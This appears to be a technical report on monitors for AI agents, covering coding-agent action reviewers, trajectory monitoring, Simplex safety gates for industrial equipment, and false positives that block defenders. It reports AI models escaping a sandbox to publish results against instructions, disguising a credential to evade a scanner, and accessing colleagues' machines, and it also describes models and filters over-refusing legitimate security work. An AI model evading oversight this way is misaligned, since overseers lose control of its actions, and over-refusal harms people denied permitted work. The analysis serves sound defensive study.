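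The false positive rate depends heavily on which actions are counted. Even if all seven refusals were mistaken, the rate would be 0.07 per cent of all actions but nearly 1 per cent of the reviewed ones. Over 200 actions, the formula gives about a 13 per cent chance of a wrongful block at the lower rate and about 86 per cent at the higher rate. Anthropic describes its 10,000 test cases only as tool calls, so it is unclear whether they include actions that auto mode would have allowed without consulting the classifier.

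In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions. It refused 99.3 per cent of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack, but the rate fell to 90.2 per cent when the researchers included data deletion and tampering. They say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

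A reviewer helps only when it is running. In July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted a user's home directory by mistake. He said this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

That same month, the reviewer appears to have made the opposite mistake, blocking legitimate actions. According to Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program changed the reviewer's instructions, and the reviewer then treated ordinary code pushes to private repositories as data exfiltration. Vaughan says it also blocked routine package publishing and scripts that replace old credentials. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms that OpenAI released the version on 9 July. Vaughan reports that version 0.144.2 fixed the problem on 13 July.

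According to the release note that Vaughan quotes for the repair, OpenAI restored the earlier reviewer after "a prompting regression", meaning a change to the reviewer's instructions had made it worse. This supports the account of a fault and a rollback. The note does not mention pushes or exfiltration, so Vaughan's article is the source for those details and for the severity of the fault.

If the account is right, the formula for accumulated errors does not apply to this fault. The formula works only if mistakes occur at random, but a faulty instruction repeats the same mistake for everyone who does the same thing. A developer who pushed code five times that day could have been blocked all five times. Looking for a safer alternative would not have helped, because there is no other ordinary way to get code into a shared repository.

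Vaughan rightly argues that no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions will improve a classifier of this kind, but a developer can replay recorded actions through the new version before releasing it. OpenAI had already tested the reviewer on actions that its employees had approved in March, and the reviewer accepted 99.1 per cent. A similar replay should have revealed a fault that blocked ordinary pushes, if the sample contained enough such pushes.

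Code pushes are also hard for a monitor to judge from the command alone, because the same command can be routine or a serious leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. Auto mode's classifier now receives that information before it decides whether to allow a push. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a simpler protection, the company's internal network policy, which allows expected destinations, blocks prohibited ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A fixed list of destinations cannot judge intent, but it is unaffected by changes to the reviewer's instructions.

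### From single actions to sequences

Auto-review examines an action only when it crosses the sandbox boundary. Auto mode's classifier can see the earlier tool calls, but it decides only whether the next one should run. An agent that works for hours or days can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how this happened with an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service. It instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox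 and published its results. OpenAI soon withdrew them, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected a login credential in the command. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. The scanner could check a command for visible credentials, but it had no record of the blocked attempt. Anyone who read the two attempts together would have seen that the second was meant to get past the scanner.

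OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of the model's actions so far. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction set by the user or the system. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is like detecting patterns across an account's requests, but within a single long task. Auto mode's limits of three and 20 blocks serve a similar purpose, but they count only actions that the classifier has already refused.

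To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no rates, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The low-severity label also deserves some doubt. In one of the missed cases, a computer had stopped responding, and the model ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model logged in to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. Little harm followed, partly by luck. The first command could have had serious consequences if it had worked on a server that supports a plant's control room.

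A trajectory monitor may need several steps to recognise a pattern, and some of those steps will already have run by then, so it cannot replace a check before each action. It also has to process more as the session goes on. The two work best together. The action check holds back anything that could do immediate damage, and the trajectory monitor looks for attempts to get around that check.

In the case of the disguised credential, the model told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner. But reasoning traces, the notes a model writes as it works towards an answer, have become less reliable evidence of what a model is doing. Auto mode ignores these traces, and one advantage of this is that a monitor that judges actions can still work when the reasoning is uninformative.

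Anthropic has reported that its internal monitoring detected models working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions (individual model responses) it monitored. This rate is low, but could still mean up to 100 cases per million completions. It also excludes cases the monitoring missed. If the monitoring detected only half of all cases, the true rate would be twice the observed one.

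## Checking commands before they reach industrial equipment

A check at the link to industrial equipment can calculate what a command would do to the machinery and block it if the result would be unsafe, whereas the monitors for coding agents judge a command from its text and context. Control engineers developed such checks in the 1990s so they could run new software on working plants without having to trust it.

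### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a design called Simplex. Factories were keeping outdated software because a faulty update could stop production. In one anecdote from the report, the last attempt to change a plant's control program had shut the process down completely, and the technician who wrote the program had since left.

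Simplex has three parts. An advanced controller runs the equipment in normal conditions and performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A trusted controller is simple enough to verify and can keep the equipment out of danger, though it may do little else. A decision module, called the gate here, hands control to the trusted controller before the advanced one can cause damage. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

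Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. Machinery has inertia, so a gate that waited for the first sign of damage would act too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the system within its limits from that point on. The gate has to switch while the state is still recoverable.

In an early demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the audience could improve the pendulum's control but not make it worse. Sha later published the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to Crenshaw's (2008) summary of that paper, a system can keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

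In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains that the gate rejects any command that might make the system unstable and accepts all others, even if they are incorrect. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747. The sophisticated controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the simpler one could also handle.

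### A water tank

Suppose an AI agent is filling a water tank that overflows at 4.0 m. The level is 3.8 m and rising by 0.5 m a minute, and the inlet valve takes 30 seconds to close. The agent sends a command to keep filling.

A simple limit check would allow this, because the level is still below 4.0 m. A Simplex gate calculates where the level would end up if the trusted controller started closing the valve immediately:

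3.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.05 m

The gate must therefore block the command, but the tank would overflow by 5 cm even if the valve started to close now. The gate should have acted at 3.75 m.

This assumes that water enters at the full rate until the valve is shut. If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, the level would rise only half as far and stop at about 3.93 m. A gate based on a steady fall could let the tank fill further, but it would underestimate the rise for a valve that passes most of its flow until the last few seconds.

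The highest level at which the gate can still act is

*h* = *H* − *r* · (*c* + *d*)

where *H* is the overflow limit, *r* is the rate at which the level rises, *c* is the time the valve takes to close, and *d* is any delay before it starts to move. A monitor that adds one second costs 8 mm. From 3.8 m the level would now reach 4.058 m, and the gate would have to act at 3.742 m instead of 3.75 m. The delay is small here because the tank fills slowly. In a vessel that filled 60 times as fast, the same second would cost half a metre.

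The gate must also allow for the time between its checks. In a three-computer version of Simplex, the other two computers replace a faulty one within two sampling periods after its error becomes detectable. If each computer sampled the level once a second, this would add as much as two seconds to *d*, or about 17 mm.

### Judging the effect instead of the wording

The gate makes this decision from the level, the flow and the valve's closing time, regardless of who sent the command or why. An intruder may get past a classifier by rewording a request, as Google DeepMind's tests showed, but rewording does not change how fast the tank fills. The gate also treats an honest agent's mistake the same way as an attack.

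"Keep filling" is harmless at 2 m and unacceptable at 3.8 m, a difference that a classifier cannot find in the text.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a safety filter for a physics laboratory where an AI agent writes programs that control equipment for trapped-ion experiments. The filter runs each program in an isolated simulation, records the signals it would send to the hardware, and checks them against preset bounds. The researchers limited the filter to protecting hardware so that people could still verify and audit it.

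This narrow scope means a gate cannot stop harm that its calculations leave out. A gate on the Monterrey utility's pumps, for example, would not have prevented the theft of the records.

### Neural networks and language models behind a gate

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a gate to check commands from neural networks that controlled a pendulum and a small wheeled robot. The networks ran in one isolated part of a chip, and the gate and a trusted controller ran in another. The trusted controller took over if a network issued a dangerous command or failed to answer in time. The researchers report that this prevented faults caused by the networks.

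Engineers can sometimes rely on checks during operation instead of proving in advance that the trusted controller is safe, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) did in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In their case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

Language models have now replaced the advanced controller in similar designs. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested them on two simulated plants, a set of mixing tanks and a chemical reactor. When a fault occurs, such as a failing pump, one agent chooses a state for the plant to return to. Another proposes either commands for the valves and pumps or new setpoints, which are the values that ordinary controllers try to maintain.

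A simulation then predicts the plan's result, and fixed rules check it against the plant's limits and interlocks, which forbid dangerous combinations of settings. If a plan fails these checks, the agents receive the reason and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over.

| Plant | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | GPT-4.1-mini | 60 of 60 |
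| Mixing tanks | GPT-4o-mini | 51 of 60 |
| Reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | 28 of 30 |
| Reactor | GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 30 |

The totals for the mixing tanks include ten runs per model that the paper does not assign to any fault. Without them, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50 runs. It did worst when the reactor's cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, succeeding in four of ten runs. The model never recovered in runs where the checks rejected its first plan.

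On the reactor, a run counted as a failure if the fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept operating. The success rates therefore measure how often the agents were useful, and a failed run is not necessarily an accident. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably propose better plans.

The results are weaker evidence about the gate because the plant was simulated, so the model that checked the plans probably matched it much better than any model matches a real plant. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and differences between the model and the plant would require more cautious checks. They also acknowledge that their simulation can test a plan only against faults that someone has already modelled.

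A gate can check performance as well as safety limits. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a filter for machines that process material in long rolls. The filter rejects a language model's proposed change if it would worsen the machine's performance, even if every value stays within its limits.

### How quickly the decision has to come

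Some equipment leaves far less time than a water tank. Protective relays in power grids detect faults such as short circuits and signal circuit breakers to open. According to Chelluri, Dolezilek and colleagues, engineers at the power company NTPC and the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, the standard IEC 61850-5 sets a transmission time of 3 milliseconds for fast protection messages, which covers only the message's travel between devices. Modern networks routinely meet this requirement when everything works, so the engineers emphasize the longest delay when something goes wrong.

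In the tests by Vyas and colleagues, a single language-model decision took about 2 to 3 seconds on average, roughly 700 to 1,000 times the limit for the relay message. A complete run, with retrieval, simulation and any retries, averaged between 33 and 52 seconds. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives a design estimate, not a measurement, of 120 to 600 milliseconds for a language model's reasoning step. Even the lower end is 40 times the relay message's limit.

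The table shows how such delays would affect the tank if the gate had to wait for the language model before closing the valve.

| Delay before the valve starts to close | Highest level at which the gate can still act |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75 m |
| 1 second | 3.74 m |
| 3 seconds (one language-model decision) | 3.73 m |
| 33 seconds (average run, mixing tanks, GPT-4.1-mini) | 3.48 m |
| 52 seconds (average run, reactor, GPT-4.1-mini) | 3.32 m |

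A real gate would have to allow for the longest possible delay instead of the average, and that maximum is hard to determine for a language model. Nesti and colleagues point out that developers optimise neural network software and hardware for average speed, so response times vary a lot.

A language-model check is therefore too slow to help open a breaker after a short circuit. It could help review the relay's settings days earlier, when an engineer proposes to change them. For the tank, a model could propose when to fill it and how far, but closing the valve should not depend on the model's answer. When a fault is slow and the plant stays stable for minutes, there is enough time for a language model to propose a recovery plan and for a gate to test it. Vyas and colleagues similarly accept these delays for batch processes and supervision, but not for systems that need a response within milliseconds.

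A command that was safe when approved may no longer be safe when it takes effect. If the gate approved "keep filling" at 3.70 m and the command took effect ten seconds later, the level would already be 3.78 m. The multi-robot system therefore gives each approved command an expiry time.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, finds that the best compromise is to let the model adjust the settings of a controller that engineers have already certified. The controller keeps its guarantees, and the engineers can limit how far the model may change the settings. The survey adds that researchers have hardly analysed whether a system stays stable when a language model makes it switch between modes.

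### What the official guidance recommends

On 3 December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published guidance stating that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because these systems may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The guidance still allows a language model to act as the advanced controller if a verified gate makes the safety decision, but it seems to rule out using a language model as the gate.

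The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because of delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system is changing control logic, operators should add points where a person must intervene, triggered, for example, by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors.

The guidance, which is voluntary, recommends mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Operators should define in advance how poor the AI's performance has to be before this happens, and staff should keep the skills to run the equipment by hand. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the industrial network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network.

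Human approval suits decisions that can wait minutes or hours, but it is too slow for a relay that must act within milliseconds. It may also not help much when requests are frequent, as Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests. Plant operators have more training and more at stake than the testers in that study, but they would still have fewer requests to judge if a gate blocked impossible or dangerous commands first.

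### What a gate misses

A gate relies on sensor readings, which may be wrong. If the tank's sensor reads 10 cm too low, a gate set to act at 3.75 m will act when the real level is 3.85 m, and the water could reach 4.10 m. A worn sensor or an intruder who has altered the signal could cause this error. The agencies suggest checking AI output against alternative sources, including vibration sensors and people's senses.

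The model of the plant can also be wrong. If a worn valve now takes 45 seconds to close, the level could rise from 3.75 m to 4.125 m even though every reading was accurate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the general problem that simple switching rules are only as good as the calculations behind them and become overcautious when those calculations are restrictive.

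Commands that are each within limits can still cause damage over time. An agent could wear out a pump's motor by starting and stopping the pump every minute, without the tank ever coming near its limit. Engineers can add rules for this, and the checks by Vyas and colleagues include limits on how fast and how often equipment moves, but a gate enforces only the limits that someone thought to write down.

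Finally, an intruder may change the gate's own settings. If the overflow limit were raised from 4.0 to 4.5 m, the gate would still work as designed but would let the tank overflow. *S3A* (2012) cites Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed an industrial controller, as proof that a trusted controller can be compromised. One remedy it describes is to move the gate and the trusted controller to a separate processor, where an intruder on the main processor cannot simply rewrite them.

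### Independent protection and the cost of stopping

A gate can fail in these ways, so a plant still needs protection that does not depend on it. Many plants have a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and shuts the process down when a reading passes a limit. The tank might have a separate float switch that cuts off the inlet.

The benefit depends on how separate the two systems are. Suppose the gate and the float switch each fail once in 100 emergencies. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 emergencies. If half of each system's failures come from a shared sensor, both fail about once in 200, which is 50 times as often.

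Digital protection can also be attacked. *PLCBench* (2026) lists Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Triton as evidence that compromised control or protection functions can affect physical operations. Simple mechanical protection is harder for attackers to reach. For example, an overflow pipe safely carries away excess water whatever the software does.

Acting earlier can make a gate safer. If the gate closed the tank's valve at 3.5 m, the level would stay below 4.0 m even with both the faulty sensor and the slow valve from the examples above. But the utility would lose a quarter of a metre of storage every day, even if neither fault ever happened.

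Acting earlier also causes more needless interventions, and even a tiny error rate matters when checks are so frequent. A gate that checks once a second and wrongly intervenes once in a million checks would do so about 32 times a year. Each intervention may only reduce efficiency if the trusted controller can keep the plant running, but if the controller can only stop the plant, there would be an unplanned shutdown about every 12 days.

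Sha and colleagues call downtime at a large industrial operation "often prohibitively expensive". According to the agencies' guidance, false alarms from AI can cause safety incidents as well as downtime, because they distract operators and lead to further mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that developers should report false alarms and successful recoveries along with response times, since a system that keeps stopping unnecessarily has not solved the safety problem.

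Stopping is not always safe either. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but if the town draws the tank down by 0.5 m an hour, a tank at 3.5 m will be empty after seven hours. The gate's designers have to set both high and low limits for the water level, and someone at the utility has to be able to reopen the valve by hand.

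## What false positives cost defenders

When a monitor wrongly blocks a request, the harm depends on who sent it. A student can rephrase a homework question, but an engineer with an intruder in her network may lose time she needs to stop the attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models refuse defenders' requests. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models.

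### Students defending a live network

The data come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend working computer systems from attacks by professionals. The researchers collected 2,390 prompts, each with its reply, and treated every prompt as legitimate because all the users were defenders. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

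A program labelled the replies by searching for set phrases. Its refusal category covered outright denials, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too general to act on. Claude refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent.

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making settings harder to attack) | 43.8% |
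| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

The attack vocabulary was a list of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". A prompt that contained one of them was 2.72 times as likely to be refused. But judging by the percentages, only about 120 prompts contained one, so roughly 250 of the 291 refused prompts must have contained none of them.

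The researchers' follow-up also suggests that the models were reacting to more than single words. They trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused, and measured how often each classifier ranked a refused prompt above an answered one. A classifier that used only the attack words and claims of authorisation did so 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning did so 83 per cent of the time. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale's website, blames the models' reliance on surface-level wording, but that explanation fits this result poorly. A defender who avoided the 11 words would probably still get refusals, because the subject of the prompt would still be close to attack.

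### How far to trust the counts

Searching for phrases is a crude way to find refusals. The program's list included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful analysis of a suspicious file might well contain either phrase, so the refusal figure for malware analysis is probably too high.

Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35 per cent to be refusals, whereas the program had labelled 50 per cent that way. The program labelled only 12 per cent of the full data as refusals, so the 200 replies cannot have been typical. The researchers' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds therefore does not follow from this check.

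The program and the human majority agreed on 80 per cent of the sample. Together, these figures imply that 35 of the 100 replies labelled as refusals were not refusals, and that 5 of the other 100 were. If the same error rates hold for the full data, about 189 of the 291 labelled refusals are real, and the program missed about 105 others. That would make 294 refusals in total, close to the published 291. The overall rate of 12 per cent may therefore be about right even though many individual labels are wrong, but five missed refusals in the sample are too few to be sure.

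The rates for single tasks are less certain. Campbell and colleagues do not give the number of prompts for each task, and 43.8 per cent could be as few as 7 of 16, which would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 20 to 70 per cent. They also say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result, so the study does not show whether refusals made anyone's defence worse.

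### From refusing models to separate monitors

The competition study measures refusals by the models themselves, not by separate monitors. A classifier trained on a written policy may flag different content, and the three models are several generations old, so the percentages cannot be applied to today's monitors. But defensive work resembles attack work, and that may well cause false positives in monitors too.

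*SkillGate* (2026) tested separate scanners that look for malicious instructions in the files people add to coding agents. On 1,500 harmless files, two scanners that matched security vocabulary produced far more false positives than SkillGate, which averaged 17. A third scanner wrongly flagged only 11, mainly because it rarely flagged anything.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested ten recent models on 430 known vulnerabilities, asking them to find and explain each flaw, write a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and write an exploit. Security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a usable weapon. The researchers counted the explanations and the 157 lower-rated proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

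Seven of the models were closed, meaning users can reach them only through a company's service. Five of these refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. Of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, only 28 came from the model itself. The other 99.5 per cent came from the provider's filter or a switch to another model. On this test, at least, separate monitors now do nearly all of the blocking that Campbell and colleagues attributed to the models.

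The monitors seem to react more to the type of work than to its danger. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430 requests for explanations, but all of the requests for proofs of concept and exploits. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93 per cent of the lower-rated proofs of concept and 76 per cent of the higher-rated ones, although the higher-rated ones should be refused more often.

Some models also refused late in a task. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before refusing, so a defender could lose a good deal of work as well as the answer. In 12 refused tasks, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace, so a late refusal can also fail to stop an attacker.

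The range of 28 to 62 per cent probably overstates what defenders lose. The researchers ended a task and recorded a refusal whenever Claude Opus 5.5 fell back to Opus 5, although a real user could have continued with the weaker model. They also ran each model only once. What counts as "safe" is a matter of opinion too, and when two experts rated the same proof of concept, they agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether it was safe. Developers that restrict such work on purpose would not consider all of these refusals mistakes.

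### What a claim of authorisation is worth

A defender whose request is refused will naturally explain that the work is authorised, but a monitor cannot simply rely on that explanation. Linder and colleagues at the security company Irregular showed why when they asked three leading models to collect password files from cloud storage and delete the logs. All three refused when the request had an openly malicious introduction, but complied when it had a different one.

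The first version was easy to refuse because few honest users say they intend harm. The second is more worrying because the models' decision depended on something a thief can leave out. The attacker in Monterrey went further and claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty.

A monitor that ignores claims altogether makes the opposite error. It has to treat the thief and the auditor alike, so blocking the thief also blocks the auditor. Linder and colleagues' experts thought the storage request might occasionally come up in an audit or an incident investigation. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* concedes that a highly restrictive policy, even one based on technical content, would probably block many useful defensive requests.

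In the competition data, claiming authorisation seemed to make refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that made the claim and 50 per cent of those that also contained attack vocabulary, though the published percentages imply that this second group had only about ten prompts. Campbell and colleagues report that refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent when they removed the claims. They describe rewriting the prompts that models had refused. If they retested only those, the rate could only fall, because a model may answer the second time by chance. A fair comparison would also have sent the original wording again.

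Their example also shows that a legitimate user can make an unsafe request. A student practicing for a competition wanted a program to scan every web application on a network and keep trying default passwords. Llama refused, then helped once the prompt no longer mentioned a try-out. Claude did much the same job for the intruder in Monterrey.

Saebo and colleagues tested four ways for users to introduce themselves in requests about 50 vulnerabilities. When the user claimed to be a student working on a lab assignment, Opus 5.5 answered 37.0 per cent of safe requests, down from 53.4 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8 per cent of risky requests, down from 54.5 per cent. The other three models hardly reacted.

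A claim is useful evidence only if it is harder for attackers to make than for defenders. Attackers can type the same sentence into a prompt as easily as defenders can, but a verified account or a scope confirmed by the network's owner at least makes lying harder. Campbell similarly wants the system to supply the authorisation separately, so the model doesn't have to judge it from the prompt.

### When nearly every alarm is false

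When attacks are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches networks for intruders. The base rate is how common attacks are in the traffic, and the fallacy is ignoring it when interpreting an alarm.

A monitor that flags 0.05 per cent of exchanges, the rate Anthropic reported for its weapons classifiers, would raise 500 flags in a million exchanges. If ten of those million exchanges were prohibited and the monitor caught them all, 10 of the 500 flags, or 2 per cent, would be correct. The table keeps the total at 500 flags and varies the number of prohibited exchanges, again assuming that the monitor misses none.

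| Prohibited exchanges per million | Flags that are right | False positives | False positives as a share of permitted exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 499 | 0.050% |
| 10 | 2% | 490 | 0.049% |
| 100 | 20% | 400 | 0.040% |
| 400 | 80% | 100 | 0.010% |

The same flag rate is compatible with a monitor that is almost always wrong and one that is usually right. In general, if *π* is the share of exchanges that are prohibited, *t* is the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* is the share of permitted exchanges that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

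*π* · *t* / [*π* · *t* + (1 − *π*) · *f*]

If ten exchanges in a million are prohibited, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000, for half the flags to be right. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and added in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the necessary rate may sometimes be unattainable. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" rate has to be.

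A low flag rate is also a poor measure of how often the monitor flags security professionals, because they make up a small part of all traffic. Suppose they account for 1,000 of the million exchanges and 300 of the 490 false positives in the second row. Their false positive rate is then about 30 per cent, while everyone else's is about 0.02 per cent. The developer still reports 0.05 per cent overall. A professional who made 20 requests in a day would be blocked about six times, while most other users would never notice the monitor.

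These shares are invented, but tests show a gap of this kind. In Google DeepMind's study of probes for cyber misuse, the selected probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a similar problem when it paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. Probes that rarely blocked harmless requests on one benchmark did worse on the matched requests. With thresholds set on other data, the main probes blocked most of the matched harmless requests, and the reference probes blocked between 9 and 18 of 70. The matched requests do not represent real traffic, but the results show why developers should report false positives separately for the people most likely to suffer them.

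### The blocked investigation at Hugging Face

In August 2026, Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, used the term "safety penalty" for the friction that safeguards create for defenders. It argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, while attackers avoid refusals by downloading unrestricted models or removing the safety training from others. Its main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Talos, a commercial model refused Hugging Face's forensic request, and switching to another model delayed the company's response to the break-in.

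Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that commercial providers' safeguards blocked the company's requests when it tried to use AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits. Hugging Face then ran it on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai.

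Fortune (2026) and SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* repeat this account, but both draw on the disclosure, so neither independently confirms it. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* adds, citing CNBC, that Claude Fable 5 was among the models Hugging Face tried.

There is much less evidence of a harmful delay. Hugging Face does not report one, and says its AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the first attempts were slower and more expensive, but that the company switched quickly. The failed attempts must have taken some time, but nobody has said how much or whether the intruder gained anything from it.

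The case also doesn't show attackers choosing unrestricted models, since the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, running with reduced safeguards in a test. In Monterrey, the attacker used Claude and GPT despite their refusals. But unrestricted models are available. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, three open-weight models refused only 15 of 3,870 requests and completed between 59 and 64 per cent of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check.

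Talos advises organisations to measure their refusal rates and to have a model they control, either on their own hardware or through a hosting company that adds no filters. A cheaper option is to send only refused requests to a smaller unrestricted model. Talos also suggests that organisations in one sector could share a model. This might suit water utilities, since few could run a large model themselves, but in a sector-wide attack they would all need the same servers at once. Hugging Face also recommends preparing a local model in advance, partly to keep attack data and stolen credentials in-house. However, it says explicitly that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

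Developers can reply that falling back to a weaker model, verified access and staged release already reduce the harm false positives do to defenders. SC Media points to OpenAI's Trusted Access and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. These measures help little if a defender has not enrolled before the emergency, or if the weaker model also refuses.

They also reply that a missed attack may do far more harm than a blocked request. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. A monitor that inconveniences thousands of engineers could therefore be worthwhile if it prevents one attack on a city's water supply. That depends on how many engineers it inconveniences and how likely it is to prevent the attack.

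### Putting a price on each error

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the basic dilemma. Acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are attackers, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. An operator can resolve it by choosing the threshold with the lowest expected cost per exchange:

*E*(*θ*) = *π* · *m*(*θ*) · *C*(miss) + (1 − *π*) · *f*(*θ*) · *C*(false) + *K*

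Here *θ* is the threshold, *m* is the share of prohibited exchanges that the monitor misses at that threshold, and *f* is the share of permitted exchanges that it flags. *C*(miss) and *C*(false) are the average costs of a missed prohibited exchange and a false positive. *K* is the cost of running the monitor. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure for intrusion detection that likewise combines operating costs with the damage from missed attacks. A measure for AI monitors also needs the middle term, which covers false positives, because these affect users.

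The invented classifier from the beginning illustrates the rule. Lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 added 25 false positives and five more catches, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than five times as harmful as a false positive. Lowering it again to 0.2 added 90 false positives and two more catches, so that change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 45 times as harmful.

The ratios rise steeply when attacks are rarer. The table compares the original case with one in which the classifier is the same but only ten requests in a million are prohibited. For each threshold, it gives the range of *C*(miss)/*C*(false) over which that threshold has the lowest expected loss of the three.

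| Prohibited requests per million | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Below 5 | 5 to 45 | Above 45 |
| 10 | Below about 10,200 | About 10,200 to 91,800 | Above about 91,800 |

The operator should also consider not blocking at all. In the second case, a threshold of 0.9 would catch six of the ten prohibited requests and wrongly flag about 5,100 permitted ones. Blocking at that threshold is better than not blocking only if a miss does at least 850 times as much harm as a false positive. The more accurate monitor, which raised 500 flags and caught all ten prohibited exchanges, would be worth using if a miss did more than 49 times as much harm, leaving aside its running cost, even though 98 per cent of its flags were wrong.

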